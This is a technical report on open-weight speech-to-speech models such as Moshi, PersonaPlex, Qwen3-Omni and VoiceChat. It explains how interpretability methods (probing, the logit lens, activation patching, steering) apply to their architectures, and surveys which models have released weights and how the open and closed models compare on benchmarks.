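# Open speech-to-speech models and the tools for interpreting them: what limits research on how voice models work

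## What speech-to-speech models are and what interpretability research needs from them

A speech-to-speech model is a single neural network that takes in spoken audio and produces spoken audio. Older voice assistants convert speech into text along the way. Speech-to-speech models don't have to, so in principle they can respond to a sigh or a whisper as well as to a word. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network turns its input into its output by examining the numbers it computes in between. This research has become a sizeable field for text models but is still small for speech-to-speech models.

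### One question by two routes

Suppose someone whispers to a voice assistant, "Is the back door locked?", because they think there is a stranger in the garden.

A cascade is a voice system built from separate components. One detects that the person has stopped talking, a speech recogniser turns the question into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The language model receives only the five words, without the whisper, the fear, the accent, the speaker's age, the hesitation before "locked" or any noise from the garden, so the reply probably comes back at full volume. An engineer could add an emotion classifier and pass its label along with the words, but would then have to decide in advance which properties of a voice matter.

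Cascades also handle timing poorly. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a speech-to-speech model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, puts the typical delay of a cascade at several seconds, compared with an average of 230 milliseconds between human speakers across ten languages. It also cites an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time. A cascade that waits for its turn can't handle this overlap, such as a user saying "shh" while it is answering.

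In a speech-to-speech model, an encoder cuts the audio into short frames and turns each into vectors or discrete tokens. A large transformer, the backbone, processes them and predicts the next piece of the model's own speech, which a decoder turns back into sound. Moshi, one such model, is full duplex, meaning it processes the user's audio while generating its own. Défossez and colleagues report a delay of 200 milliseconds in practice. Moshi also predicts the text of the words it is about to speak, just ahead of the audio, because this made its speech more coherent.

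Cascades are not obsolete. The site where Kyutai's *Post-training speech models for better interactivity* (2026) appears lists a cascade, Unmute, alongside Moshi. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey by Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), found that cascades typically do better on tasks about meaning and worse on tasks about the speaker or the tone of voice. The survey also separates out models that take in speech but answer only in text. Much of the interpretability evidence so far comes from these models, so it is less useful for understanding how models produce speech.

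A model that can hear a voice may not use how it sounds. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) looks at tasks where the audio A adds almost no information about the correct answer Y once the transcript T is known (I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0). On such tasks, a speech model and a cascade built on the same language model should give the same answer to each item, including the same wrong answers. For example, the transcript is enough to answer a question about whether the door is locked, but deciding whether to answer quietly also depends on how the speaker sounds.

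Billa compared three open speech models with matched cascades, in which the Whisper speech recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model from inside the speech model answers from the transcript. On news topics, Ultravox, which takes speech and returns text, agreed with its cascade at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, another speech-to-text model, agreed less with its own cascade (kappa of 0.54 to 0.85). On emotion recognition, where tone ought to help, the three open models scored 30 to 44% and the strongest cascade scored 52%.

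Scores like these don't show what happened to the tone. The encoder might have lost it, or it might have reached the last layer without affecting the answer. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out which.

### Layers, activations and hooks

A transformer works on a sequence of positions. In a text model, each position holds a token, usually a word or part of one, and in a speech model it may hold one frame of sound. Each position starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical text model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and Moshi's backbone has the same dimensions.

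Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + feedforward(x)

The residual stream is the running vector that each layer adds to (leaving out some rescaling). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts it into a score for every token the model could produce next.

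A model's weights are the numbers fixed by training. Its activations are the vectors it computes for each input, so a whispered question produces different activations from the same question in an ordinary voice, even though the weights are the same. A hook is code attached to one part of the network that copies or overwrites that part's activations as the model runs. At 12.5 frames a second, two seconds of whispering makes 25 positions, and recording the residual stream at those positions after each of 32 layers yields about 3.3 million numbers.

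### Five methods applied to a whisper

Take two recordings of the same person asking about the back door, one whispered and one in an ordinary voice.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually of the form Wh + b, that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether speech is whispered or ordinary, from an activation h. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from four open models to distinguish seven speaking styles, including whispering, and tested each probe on a speaker who was not in its training data. Accuracy peaked at about 82 to 85% in the upper layers of every audio encoder, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

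A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Style stayed 78 to 80% decodable throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model, yet when asked to describe the tone, the model identified whispering in only 1.18% of cases. Qwen2.5-Omni, which also generates speech, identified it in 93.94%. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which were trained on the seven labels, while the models answered an open question. The gap is smaller for a simpler property, the speaker's gender. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) read gender from Qwen2-Audio's encoder with 94.6% accuracy and got 87.8% by asking the model.

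The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream r at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix E, giving z = Er, which scores each token as if that layer were the last. With the whispered question, a researcher would look for the layer at which "door" and "locked" score highest. Billa found almost no transcript words in Ultravox's first twelve layers, but at the last layer 34% of the decoded tokens matched the transcript, so the model had formed a rough transcript without being given one.

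Activation patching tests for causes. The researcher runs the model on the whispered recording and, at one chosen component, swaps in the activation from the ordinary recording. Glazer and colleagues write the general form as

ã = (1 − α)·a_original + α·a_reference

so that α = 1 is a full swap. If a hushed reply turns into an ordinary one, that component carried something about the whisper that mattered to the reply.

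In a related test, Billa erased the activation directions that predicted text, and accuracy fell to almost nothing on every task in both models. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only four points. But random erasure also cut the emotion score by more than half, so the emotion result deserves little weight.

Individual neurons are hard to study because they often respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists this among the field's main obstacles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active on whispered frames and inactive on ordinary ones. The researcher would then play the clips that activate it most to check that it tracks whispering and not just low volume.

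Steering changes a model's output by adding a direction v, scaled by β, to its activations h, giving h + βv. The direction could be the average activation over whispered recordings minus the average over ordinary ones. If adding it while the model processes an ordinary voice makes the model answer as though the person had whispered, the direction has some control over behaviour.

### What "open" covers

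All five methods need the weights. Developers who call a model open may mean a good deal more than that, or only that.

| What the developer provides | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Access through a product or interface | Send in recordings and compare the replies |
| Weights, with code to run them | Probe, patch, steer, train sparse autoencoders, fine-tune |
| Training code | See exactly how training worked; repeat it on other data |
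| Training data | Check which voices and sentences the model met; with the code, retrain after changing one thing |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Find out when an ability or an internal feature appears |

Arora and colleagues count a model as publicly available if its weights are public. They report that "very few" spoken language models also come with code, checkpoints and training data. In their view, this makes a full comparison of approaches virtually impossible.

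The whisper result shows a limit of having only downloaded weights. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's sensitivity to tone to its training in speech generation, which Qwen2-Audio lacked, and treat the two models' architectures as essentially the same. But by their own description, the models also differ in the number of language-model layers and in the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model. Their explanation may well be right, but confirming it would require two training runs that differ only in the speech-generation objective.

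### Scarce materials or scarce researchers

The claim to examine is that shortages of models, instruments, stimuli and compute hold back speech interpretability more than any shortage of ideas.

Billa's study ran into three of these. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best sarcasm score of any system tested, 68.1%, but it was the only one whose activations Billa could not access. Phi-4-Multimodal had open weights, but Billa did not probe it because its architecture was too different from the others. For the tasks that needed only a transcript, Billa used synthetic voices, whose less natural prosody may have inflated some of the effects. It is harder to judge how much compute limits research. The volume of activations grows quickly, but Arora and colleagues also cite a good speech-only model trained in 24 hours on a single GPU.

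The rival explanation is that few researchers have tried. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues keep a reading list for their tutorial *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, held at the Interspeech conference in August 2025. The list is incomplete, but it has only five entries under causal analyses, and most of it concerns speech encoders, recognition and synthesis, not conversational models. *Unboxing the Black Box* stresses that the work is also slow and needs specialists, so a shortage of just a few people could explain why many results are missing. Those who do try can get quite far. Billa had no institutional affiliation, and Koduru and colleagues were four people at one university working with public models and a public dataset.

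Both explanations fit the small amount of published research, so the shortage is weak evidence for either. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues described speech as lagging behind other kinds of data in *Explainability for Speech Models* (2024). *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) still called the interpretability of speech language models underexplored.

How research changes when more models, tools or data become available is better evidence of what was limiting it. If a new toolkit or set of matched recordings leads to a run of studies that nobody could have done before, the field lacked materials. It lacked researchers if well-documented open models go unexamined for a year or two. Researchers' reasons for stopping are also evidence, but only when they come from failed or curtailed attempts, which people rarely publish. The two shortages are also linked, since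 a lack of materials makes the field harder to enter and so keeps people out.

A third possibility, which proponents of the bottleneck claim tend to dismiss, is that researchers lack reliable methods for speech. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tested standard techniques for finding which parts of an input drive an output. These were generally unreliable on speech, except when the researcher altered whole words at a time in tasks that depended on words. Anyone can run these techniques, and more GPUs would not make them reliable, so the problem looks like a shortage of ideas.

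The studies by Billa and by Koduru and colleagues favour the rival explanation for models that turn speech into text. They provide much less evidence about models that talk. Koduru and colleagues included two models that generate speech, but judged them by their verbal descriptions of tone, not by how their spoken replies sounded. A better test would be for a similarly small team to try to trace a whisper through a full-duplex model and into the sound of its answer, and report what stopped them if they failed.

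## Which speech-to-speech models have open weights and which do not

In early December 2026, about half a dozen full-duplex models had weights available to download. Moshi's have been public since September 2024, and those of at least three others were released during 2026. The companies with the best-known voice products don't publish the weights for them. Alibaba used to release the weights of its voice models but did not release those of its 2026 model.

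### What anyone can download

The table lists the main open models in order of release. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model, developer and release | Size | Licence for the weights | How it produces speech | Conversation | Missing from the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni (Xie and Wu), August 2024 | 0.5B | MIT | Speech and text tokens in parallel | Turn-based | Training code |
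| Moshi (Kyutai), September 2024 | 7B | CC BY 4.0 | Speech and text tokens in parallel | Full duplex | Training data, original training code |
| GLM-4-Voice (Zhipu AI), October 2024 | 9B | Zhipu's own licence | Speech and text tokens in alternation | Turn-based | Training data |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (Alibaba), March 2025 | 7B | Apache 2.0 | Separate speech module | Turn-based | Training data, codec encoder |
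| Qwen3-Omni (Alibaba), September 2025 | 30B, 3B active per token | Apache 2.0 | Separate speech module | Turn-based | Training data, codec encoder |
| PersonaPlex (NVIDIA), January 2026 | 7B | NVIDIA Open Model License | As in Moshi | Full duplex | Moshi's training data |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (OpenBMB), February 2026 | 9B | Apache 2.0 | Separate speech module | Full duplex | Training data |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat (NVIDIA), July 2026 | 11B | OpenMDW 1.1 | Separate speech decoder | Full duplex | Part of the training data |

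NVIDIA's comparisons include Freeze-Omni, a 7B model, among the open full-duplex systems. Standard Intelligence built hertz-dev, which takes in two audio channels (one for the person, one for itself) and runs eight times a second. It is a base model that hasn't been tuned to behave as an assistant, so it handles conversation poorly, but it is useful for studying what a model learns from audio before tuning. Most developers release only the finished conversational version.

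Some releases also leave out the codec encoder, which is a less obvious gap than the training data. A neural audio codec has an encoder that converts recordings into tokens and a decoder that converts tokens back into sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba released the decoder for the model's own voice but not the encoder. A researcher can therefore listen to Qwen3-Omni's reply but can't convert a recording of a person whispering a reply into the model's output tokens and feed them back in as though the model had whispered it. This is possible with Moshi because Kyutai released both the encoder and the decoder.

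Training data is the most common gap in these releases. Kyutai's codec learned from 7 million hours of mostly English speech, and *Okay, But Please Don’t Stop Talking* describes the sources as undisclosed. For Qwen2.5-Omni, *Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights* gives quantities, such as 300 billion tokens of audio, but readers can't tell from these whether the training audio included whispering. NVIDIA discloses more about VoiceChat. Its model card, *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* (2026), lists about 550,000 hours of audio and names most of the collections. Anyone can get some of them, such as LibriTTS and VCTK, but nobody outside the company could rebuild the internal set of speakers or the data listed only as "Publicly available internet scale data".

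Licences are a smaller obstacle. All of the ones above let a researcher run the model and study its activations, though they differ on commercial use and on the conditions for sharing altered weights. NVIDIA released VoiceChat's weights under OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, but describes the model as ready "for research purposes only". It also offers the same model in a ready-made container under a different licence meant for evaluation, so the terms depend on which package a researcher uses. The weights are the better choice for interpretability anyway, because it is awkward to attach hooks inside a container that serves a finished model.

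Moshi has been available for more than two years, yet Billa and Glazer and colleagues, who all published during that time, chose models that answer in text. This is weak evidence against the idea that missing weights explain how little is known about full-duplex models, because a downloadable model can still be hard to work with, and Qwen2-Audio may just have been easier.

### Eight models, fewer families

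NVIDIA built PersonaPlex from Moshi's weights and kept Moshi's architecture. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaPlex*, began each conversation with a text description of a role, such as an agent for a health insurer, and a short voice sample, so that the model could take on that role and voice. They fine-tuned it on 1,840 hours of synthetic customer-service calls and 410 hours of synthetic questions and answers. Training took six hours on eight A100 GPUs.

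The change was large for so little training. On a test of customer-service roles, in which a language model scores the answers out of 5, the score rose from Moshi's 1.75 to 4.48. Similarity to the requested voice rose from 0.10 to 0.57. A quarter of the data produced most of these gains, with a test score of 4.20 and a voice similarity of 0.54.

Moshi and PersonaPlex are an unusually good pair for interpretability because they have the same layers and the same starting point, so a researcher can run one recording through both and compare activations position by position. Scores can't show whether a few hundred hours of audio taught Moshi to hold a role, or whether Moshi already had most of the ability and fine-tuning mainly gave people a way to ask for it. The second explanation seems more likely for the voice, given how little data it took, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

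The checkpoint that NVIDIA released is not the one used in the main experiments. Roy and colleagues trained the released version on a further 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations from the Fisher corpus and replaced the voices in the synthetic calls. Comparing it with Moshi therefore mixes the effects of role prompts, new voices and training on real conversations.

Because Moshi and PersonaPlex are so closely related, they provide weak independent evidence. If both have a feature for hesitation, PersonaPlex may only have inherited it. Other relatives of Moshi would add little more. The page *Request access to the Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* lists Sakana AI's KAME and Kyutai's Moshi as a single entry, which suggests that KAME is another relative. It lists Raon-SpeechChat, from the games company KRAFTON, separately.

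The other common base is Alibaba's Qwen family of text models. Mini-Omni was built on Qwen2-0.5B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on Qwen3-8B, and the two Qwen-Omni models come from the same family. So four of the eight models in the table are based on Qwen, two on Moshi, and two, GLM-4-Voice and VoiceChat, on neither. VoiceChat uses NVIDIA's own Nemotron Nano v2 as its language model, but it is still connected to the others through its training data. NVIDIA trained it partly on PersonaPlex's training sets, which contain dialogues written by language models, including Qwen3-32B.

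For a claim about speech models in general, the choice of models to test matters more than the number. A result found in Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 might be specific to Qwen, whereas Moshi, Qwen3-Omni and VoiceChat cover three different text backbones and at least two ways of producing speech.

### What companies keep to themselves

OpenAI made speech-to-speech models widely known with GPT-4o in 2024, and researchers still use its voice mode as a point of reference. Its successors are GPT-Realtime-2, for developers, and GPT-Live-1, in ChatGPT. Google has Gemini Live, and Thinking Machines Lab has TML-Interaction-Small. People can talk to these models, but the companies have not released the weights.

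In GPT-Live-1, one model handles the conversation and passes harder questions to a version of GPT-5.5 running in the background, so it isn't clear that researchers should ask for the weights of a single model. In OpenAI's own tests, the combination scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for the voice mode it replaced. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the background model.

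Alibaba used to be the most generous supplier of open weights. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor to Qwen3-Omni that has "hundreds of billions of parameters", was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual data, and is available only through an API. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, published at the end of March 2026, noted that Alibaba had released no weights and named no licence, unlike with earlier models.

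Alibaba's later Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash also launched without weights. It accepts audio and visual input but answers only in text, according to Developpez.com's *Alibaba lance Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, un modèle d'IA omnimodal capable de produire des vidéos*. Alibaba's documentation directs developers who need speech output to Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, a full-duplex voice model, on 30 November. The announcement in Yicai's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live 正式发布* (2026) does not mention weights.

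On the same day, Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-Jev, an audio model whose weights are public and which can run on a single GPU, according to *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev模型* (杨, 2026). The model takes recorded audio and outputs a judgement, such as whether two clips come from the same speaker or whether someone has finished talking. Researchers could use it to study how a model detects the end of a turn, but not how a model sets the tone of its reply, because it can't produce speech.

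Alibaba's reasons for withholding Qwen3.5-Omni's weights are unclear, but the likeliest is commercial value, since businesses pay for live voice by the minute. Alibaba hasn't given up on open weights, as it released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Size can't be the whole reason either, because the open Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters. Worry about cloned voices would be understandable, because Qwen3.5-Omni can clone a voice from a sample, but so can Qwen3-TTS, a small text-to-speech model that Alibaba released under Apache 2.0 in January.

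Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, from October 2026, introduces separate speech-to-text and text-to-speech models, with software to connect them to a language model. It looks like a second case of a company closing its models, but it matters less here because this is a cascade, and opening it would not have given researchers another speech-to-speech model. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, found nothing to download on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where every earlier Voxtral had appeared. The headline slightly overstates the restriction, since Mistral also offers "self-deployment" on a customer's own machines. Customers may therefore hold a copy, but that does not make the weights publicly available. Mistral open-sourced a tool for normalising transcripts in *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical account from 1 December.

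More full-duplex models now have open weights. In 2025 the choice was Moshi and a couple of rougher alternatives, and PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and VoiceChat have since joined them. This growth depends heavily on NVIDIA, which released two of the three newcomers and could start withholding weights. Alibaba has already done so with its newer talking models, and its best open one is still the one from September 2025, so the open supply of the most capable models has narrowed. For interpretability, the growth in full-duplex models probably matters more, because a method that works on a 7B model is useful and few university groups could comfortably run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The lack of open weights for the most capable models is mainly a problem for testing whether findings hold for the systems that people actually use.

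### How far behind the open models are

Full-Duplex-Bench measures conversational timing. It plays a user's speech to a model and records when the model starts talking. The model should stay quiet when the user pauses for thought and answer promptly once the user has finished. In another part of the test, the user interrupts the model, and GPT-4o scores the model's new answer out of 5.

| Full-Duplex-Bench measure | Moshi | PersonaPlex (released version) | VoiceChat | Gemini Live |
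|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke during a pause, synthetic speech (lower is better) | 98.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| Spoke during a pause, recorded conversations (lower is better) | 98.0% | 43.1% | 25.5% | 31.0% |
| Answered when the user had finished | 94.1% | 90.8% | 82% | 65.5% |
| Delay before that answer | 0.27 s | 0.17 s | 0.45 s | 1.30 s |
| Answer after an interruption, out of 5 | 0.77 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 3.38 |

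The VoiceChat figures come from NVIDIA and the rest from Roy and colleagues, who also work there, so one company measured its own models and a competitor's. Gemini Live changes often, and its measured delay probably includes network time to Google's servers. Still, the margins are wide, and these figures give no sign that open models are worse at timing their speech, except for Moshi, which replies fast but talks over nearly every pause.

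The models scored closer together when Roy and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how natural the conversations sounded. PersonaPlex got 3.90 and Gemini 3.72, each with a margin of error of about 0.15, so PersonaPlex's lead could be noise. Its lead was clearer on the customer-service conversations (3.59 against 3.22), where it had the advantage of being trained on that kind of call. Gemini scored higher on keeping to the role, at 4.73 to 4.48.

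The gap between open and closed models is large on knowledge and reasoning. VoiceBench tests spoken assistants on open questions, multiple choice, following instructions and adversarial requests. VoiceChat scored 55.1 based on its text output, and NVIDIA ranks it second among open full-duplex models. The Decoder reports scores of 93.1 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the larger closed version, and 88.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open model trails the best closed one by 38 points, though each company ran its own evaluation.

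Most of that difference may come from model size and full duplex rather than openness. Qwen3.5-Omni is far larger than VoiceChat, which has 11B parameters. Full duplex also seems to reduce performance by itself. NVIDIA warns that VoiceChat may know less and follow instructions less well than the text model inside it, because the company sacrificed some of both abilities for natural conversation. Qwen3-Omni, which is open and takes turns, had the best result of any model on 22 of 36 audio and audio-visual tests when it came out. So a researcher who uses only open weights has to choose between a model that converses fluently and one that reasons well.

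The choice of model limits which questions are worth asking. Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 reasoning problems read aloud. In NVIDIA's comparison, VoiceChat got 37.0% right, Freeze-Omni 33.4%, PersonaPlex 19.1% and Moshi 4.4%. Anyone who uses Moshi to study how a model reasons through spoken problems will mostly be studying failures. Moshi is much more useful for studying why a model interrupts, since it does so almost every time. PersonaPlex, a closely related model, interrupts much less and can serve as a comparison.

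### Dessa's offer to safety researchers

On 23 October 2026, the payments company Block announced a full-duplex model called Dessa. According to Block's *Dessa*, the model was trained from scratch on recorded human conversation alone, without text. Block trained it on a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and says it runs faster than real time on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip.

If that is right, access to Dessa's internals would be valuable. Every model in the table above produces text as well as speech, and most of them began as text models. When a probe finds words inside one, it is hard to tell whether the model learned them from speech or inherited them from the text model. A model trained without text would help to separate the two. dGSLM, one of the older models of this kind, learned to take turns but little else. In the Full-Duplex-Bench results of Roy and colleagues,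 it took its turn 97.5% of the time but scored 0.2 out of 5 for its answers after an interruption.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Dessa does better. The Indian Express noted that it was behind a waitlist and that Block had released no weights, parameter count, API or evaluation, so the only evidence was Block's own recordings. In one of these, described in NDTV Profit's *Jack Dorsey's Block Unveils Dessa AI Model That Laughs*, Dessa mistakes the person it is talking to for someone called Ronaldo.

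Block wrote that it was giving "a small group of AI safety researchers early access" so that they could find risks it had not anticipated, and it invited researchers to get in touch. It is unclear whether anyone has started using the model. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) described access as already open on 24 October, while NDTV Profit wrote that researchers "will receive" it. Both seem to paraphrase the same Block page, so neither is much evidence. No researcher appears to have published an account of using the model since then.

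The terms of access matter more than the date, and Block's invitation leaves open whether researchers would get the weights or only a chance to talk to Dessa. They could look for harmful replies just by talking to it, which may be all Block has in mind. But they would need to read its activations to find out how a model without text represents a word. Since Dessa runs on a laptop, Block could lend out a copy under a confidentiality agreement without building anything new.

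## How the open models are built and where their activations can be read

Speech-to-speech models have to combine text and audio that run at different speeds. English speech contains three or four text tokens a second. Moshi and Qwen3-Omni both generate 12.5 frames of audio a second, with 8 tokens per frame in Moshi and 16 in Qwen3-Omni. Developers have combined text and audio in at least four ways, and their choice affects what a researcher can learn by reading or changing an activation. In the example used for each design, the model receives the whispered question about the back door and answers, "Yes, it's locked."

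### Moshi puts each frame through one state

Moshi handles 17 tokens in each 80-millisecond frame. Eight are for the user's audio, eight for its own audio and one for text. It looks up a learned vector for each token and adds all 17 vectors together. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLM-Audio*, describe a model with the same basic design, and their equation for the input at frame t amounts to

e_t = text(w_t) + Σ listen_q(u_{t,q}) + Σ speak_q(a_{t,q})

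Here w_t is the text token, u_{t,q} are the user's audio tokens and a_{t,q} are the model's audio tokens, with q from 1 to 8. The backbone computes a state from all the frames so far, h_t = F(e_0, …, e_t).

Adding the vectors keeps the sequence short. Défossez and colleagues calculate that five minutes of one speaker would take up 30,000 positions if every audio token had its own position. With the vectors added, four minutes of two-way conversation take up 3,000.

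From h_t, Moshi predicts the text token for the next frame and then the eight tokens of its own audio:

p(w_{t+1}, a_{t+1} | h_t) = p(w_{t+1} | h_t) × Π p(a_{t+1,q} | h_t, w_{t+1}, a_{t+1,1}, …, a_{t+1,q−1})

A single linear layer scores each of 32,000 text tokens. The depth transformer has six layers with vectors of 1,024 numbers, and it picks the eight audio tokens one at a time, each from a list of 2,048. Moshi's codec, Mimi, turns these tokens into sound.

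In its full design, Défossez and colleagues' Moshi also predicts the user's audio, but during a conversation it discards these predictions and uses the user's actual audio. The predictions could help researchers study turn-taking by showing whether Moshi predicts that the user will keep talking. However, the version in Hugging Face's Transformers library generates only eight audio tokens per frame by default, which is enough for Moshi's own voice but not the user's.

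The earliest place to intervene is before Moshi adds the streams' vectors together. A researcher can replace the eight listening vectors from the whispered recording with those from the ordinary one and leave Moshi's own streams unchanged. PersonaPlex's prompts also rely on the streams being separate. To set a role, Roy and colleagues force the description into the model's text stream while its audio stream stays silent. To set a voice, they put a speech sample into the audio stream and padding into the text stream. A 440 Hz tone fills the user's stream during both prompts.

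Once the 17 vectors are added together at one position, a hook on the residual stream can't copy the user's part alone. A probe might still find directions that mostly reflect the user's voice, but the researcher would have to show this by varying one stream at a time.

The last backbone state, h_t, is especially useful because the depth transformer keeps no memory of earlier frames. Anything in the conversation that affects how the next frame sounds must reach the depth transformer through h_t or the text token. Yao and colleagues report that h_t held enough information to generate text and audio in their model.

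Changing only the direction that a probe associates with whispering would be a better test than swapping all of h_t at every frame. With the same text, a full swap would just reproduce the other reply, which would prove little. The choice of layer also matters, because a change to h_t affects later frames only through the tokens that Moshi picks, whereas a change in an earlier layer also alters what later frames take in through attention.

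The first of the eight audio tokens for each 80-millisecond frame carries most of the phonetic content, and Moshi delays the other seven by one frame because this made its speech more stable. At any step, the backbone therefore receives the phonetic token for one frame together with the acoustic detail of the frame before it. A researcher looking for the moment when a whisper becomes detectable could be off by one frame.

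### The inner monologue and its padding

Moshi's text stream, which Kyutai calls the inner monologue, contains the words Moshi speaks, lined up with the audio. When a word starts, its text tokens go into consecutive frames, and padding tokens fill the frames until the next word. An end-of-padding token comes just before each new word. For "Yes, it's locked", the stream might be: end of padding, "yes", padding, padding, end of padding, "it's", padding, end of padding, "locked", padding. About 65% of the text tokens in English conversation are padding.

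Those padding tokens control when Moshi talks. Défossez and colleagues note that forcing an end-of-padding token makes Moshi start speaking immediately, and Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* that forcing a padding token keeps it silent. The score for the end-of-padding token therefore measures how close Moshi is to speaking, even in frames where it stays quiet. Comparing this score in Moshi and PersonaPlex while a user pauses would be an easy first step in investigating why Moshi interrupts so much more often.

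Yao and colleagues argue that breaking up sentences with padding weakens the underlying language model. Their own model, FLM-Audio, writes a whole sentence without gaps and then fills the text stream with waiting tokens until the voice catches up. The text may therefore run ahead of the voice, for example reaching "locked" while the voice is still on "yes". This would suit a study of how a model keeps track of words it has yet to say, but the position of a text token no longer shows when the model speaks the word.

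### Two targets for the logit lens

In a text model, the logit lens applies the model's single output layer to an intermediate state. Moshi has two kinds of output, so a researcher has to choose which one to read.

Text predictions are simple to read from an intermediate layer. A researcher takes the residual stream from, say, layer 20 of the backbone and applies the linear layer that normally produces text scores. If "locked" ranks highly before Moshi speaks it, the model had already begun to predict it. Most frames should favour padding, so an average over all frames would hide those that favour words.

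The logit lens is harder to apply to audio tokens because no single matrix turns a backbone state into audio token scores. A researcher can apply it inside the depth transformer, using the output layer for the relevant audio token. This shows how the choice of token develops over the depth transformer's six small layers, but not over the 32 backbone layers before them. The researcher can also run the depth transformer on an intermediate backbone state. But it was trained only on final states, so strange results might come from that mismatch rather than from how Moshi works.

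The depth transformer also uses different weights for each of the eight audio tokens. A probe that works at the first token may fail at the fifth because the model encodes the same information differently there. Testing all eight separately is more work, but without it researchers can easily mistake a failed probe for evidence that the information is missing.

### Thinker and Talker

Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni each use two transformers. The Thinker takes in the audio and generates a text reply, and the Talker generates the speech tokens.

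In Qwen3-Omni, an encoder turns each 80 milliseconds of the whispered question into one vector. The Thinker processes these vectors and outputs "yes". The Talker predicts the first of 16 audio tokens for each frame, and a module with 80 million parameters predicts the other 15. A convolutional network called Code2Wav turns all 16 into sound.

The two versions differ in what the Thinker passes to the Talker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states, including those for the text that the Thinker is writing. In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker receives hidden states only for the audio and visual input. It receives the text itself from earlier turns and from the current reply as the Thinker writes it. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team made this change because text tokens and their representations carry effectively the same information about textual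 content, and because the Talker needs the audio and visual features for tasks such as keeping a speaker's prosody in translation.

The change makes Qwen3-Omni particularly good for studying how a whispered question affects the spoken reply. The whisper can change the reply's words, or it can affect the speech through the audio features. To test the effect of the features, a researcher can fix the text as "Yes, it's locked", replace the features from the whispered question with those from the question asked in an ordinary voice, and listen for a difference. The Qwen Team designed the Talker to accept text from outside the Thinker, so fixing the words doesn't require an unnatural intervention.

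In Qwen2.5-Omni, the hidden state for "locked" might also contain information about how to say the word, because the Thinker computed it after processing the whisper. If it does, the Qwen Team's first reason is incomplete, since the word alone would contain less information than its hidden state. A researcher could test this by swapping only the text tokens' hidden states. In Qwen3-Omni, the same swap could affect the voice only by changing the words the Thinker writes next.

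The Talker is harder to isolate than Moshi's depth transformer because it has its own access to the conversation. Yao and colleagues point out that Talker-like designs have to gather context again, while their depth transformer uses only the current state. Two seconds of whispering gives Qwen3-Omni's Talker 25 positions to draw on. Changing one of them might have no effect if the other 24 carry the same information, so a null result would be weak evidence that the whisper doesn't matter.

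Both of Qwen3-Omni's transformers are mixtures of experts, so only some of their sub-networks run for each token. The Talker uses about 0.3 billion of its 3 billion parameters per token. A researcher can record which experts run on whispered input. But patching is more complicated, because changing an activation can also change which experts run later.

### Recovering Qwen3-Omni's missing encoder

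Alibaba chose not to release the encoder for Qwen3-Omni's speech tokens, but this matters less now that *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) has shown that the tokens use the first 16 codebooks of Mimi, Moshi's codec. Each part of Qwen3-Omni that handles speech tokens has a table with one learned vector per token. Chen tried to predict these tables from the vectors in Mimi's codebooks. Each table could be predicted from the corresponding codebook (R² of 0.25 to 0.89) but not from any other. The vectors of another Qwen codec with the same architecture as Mimi did not predict any of the tables.

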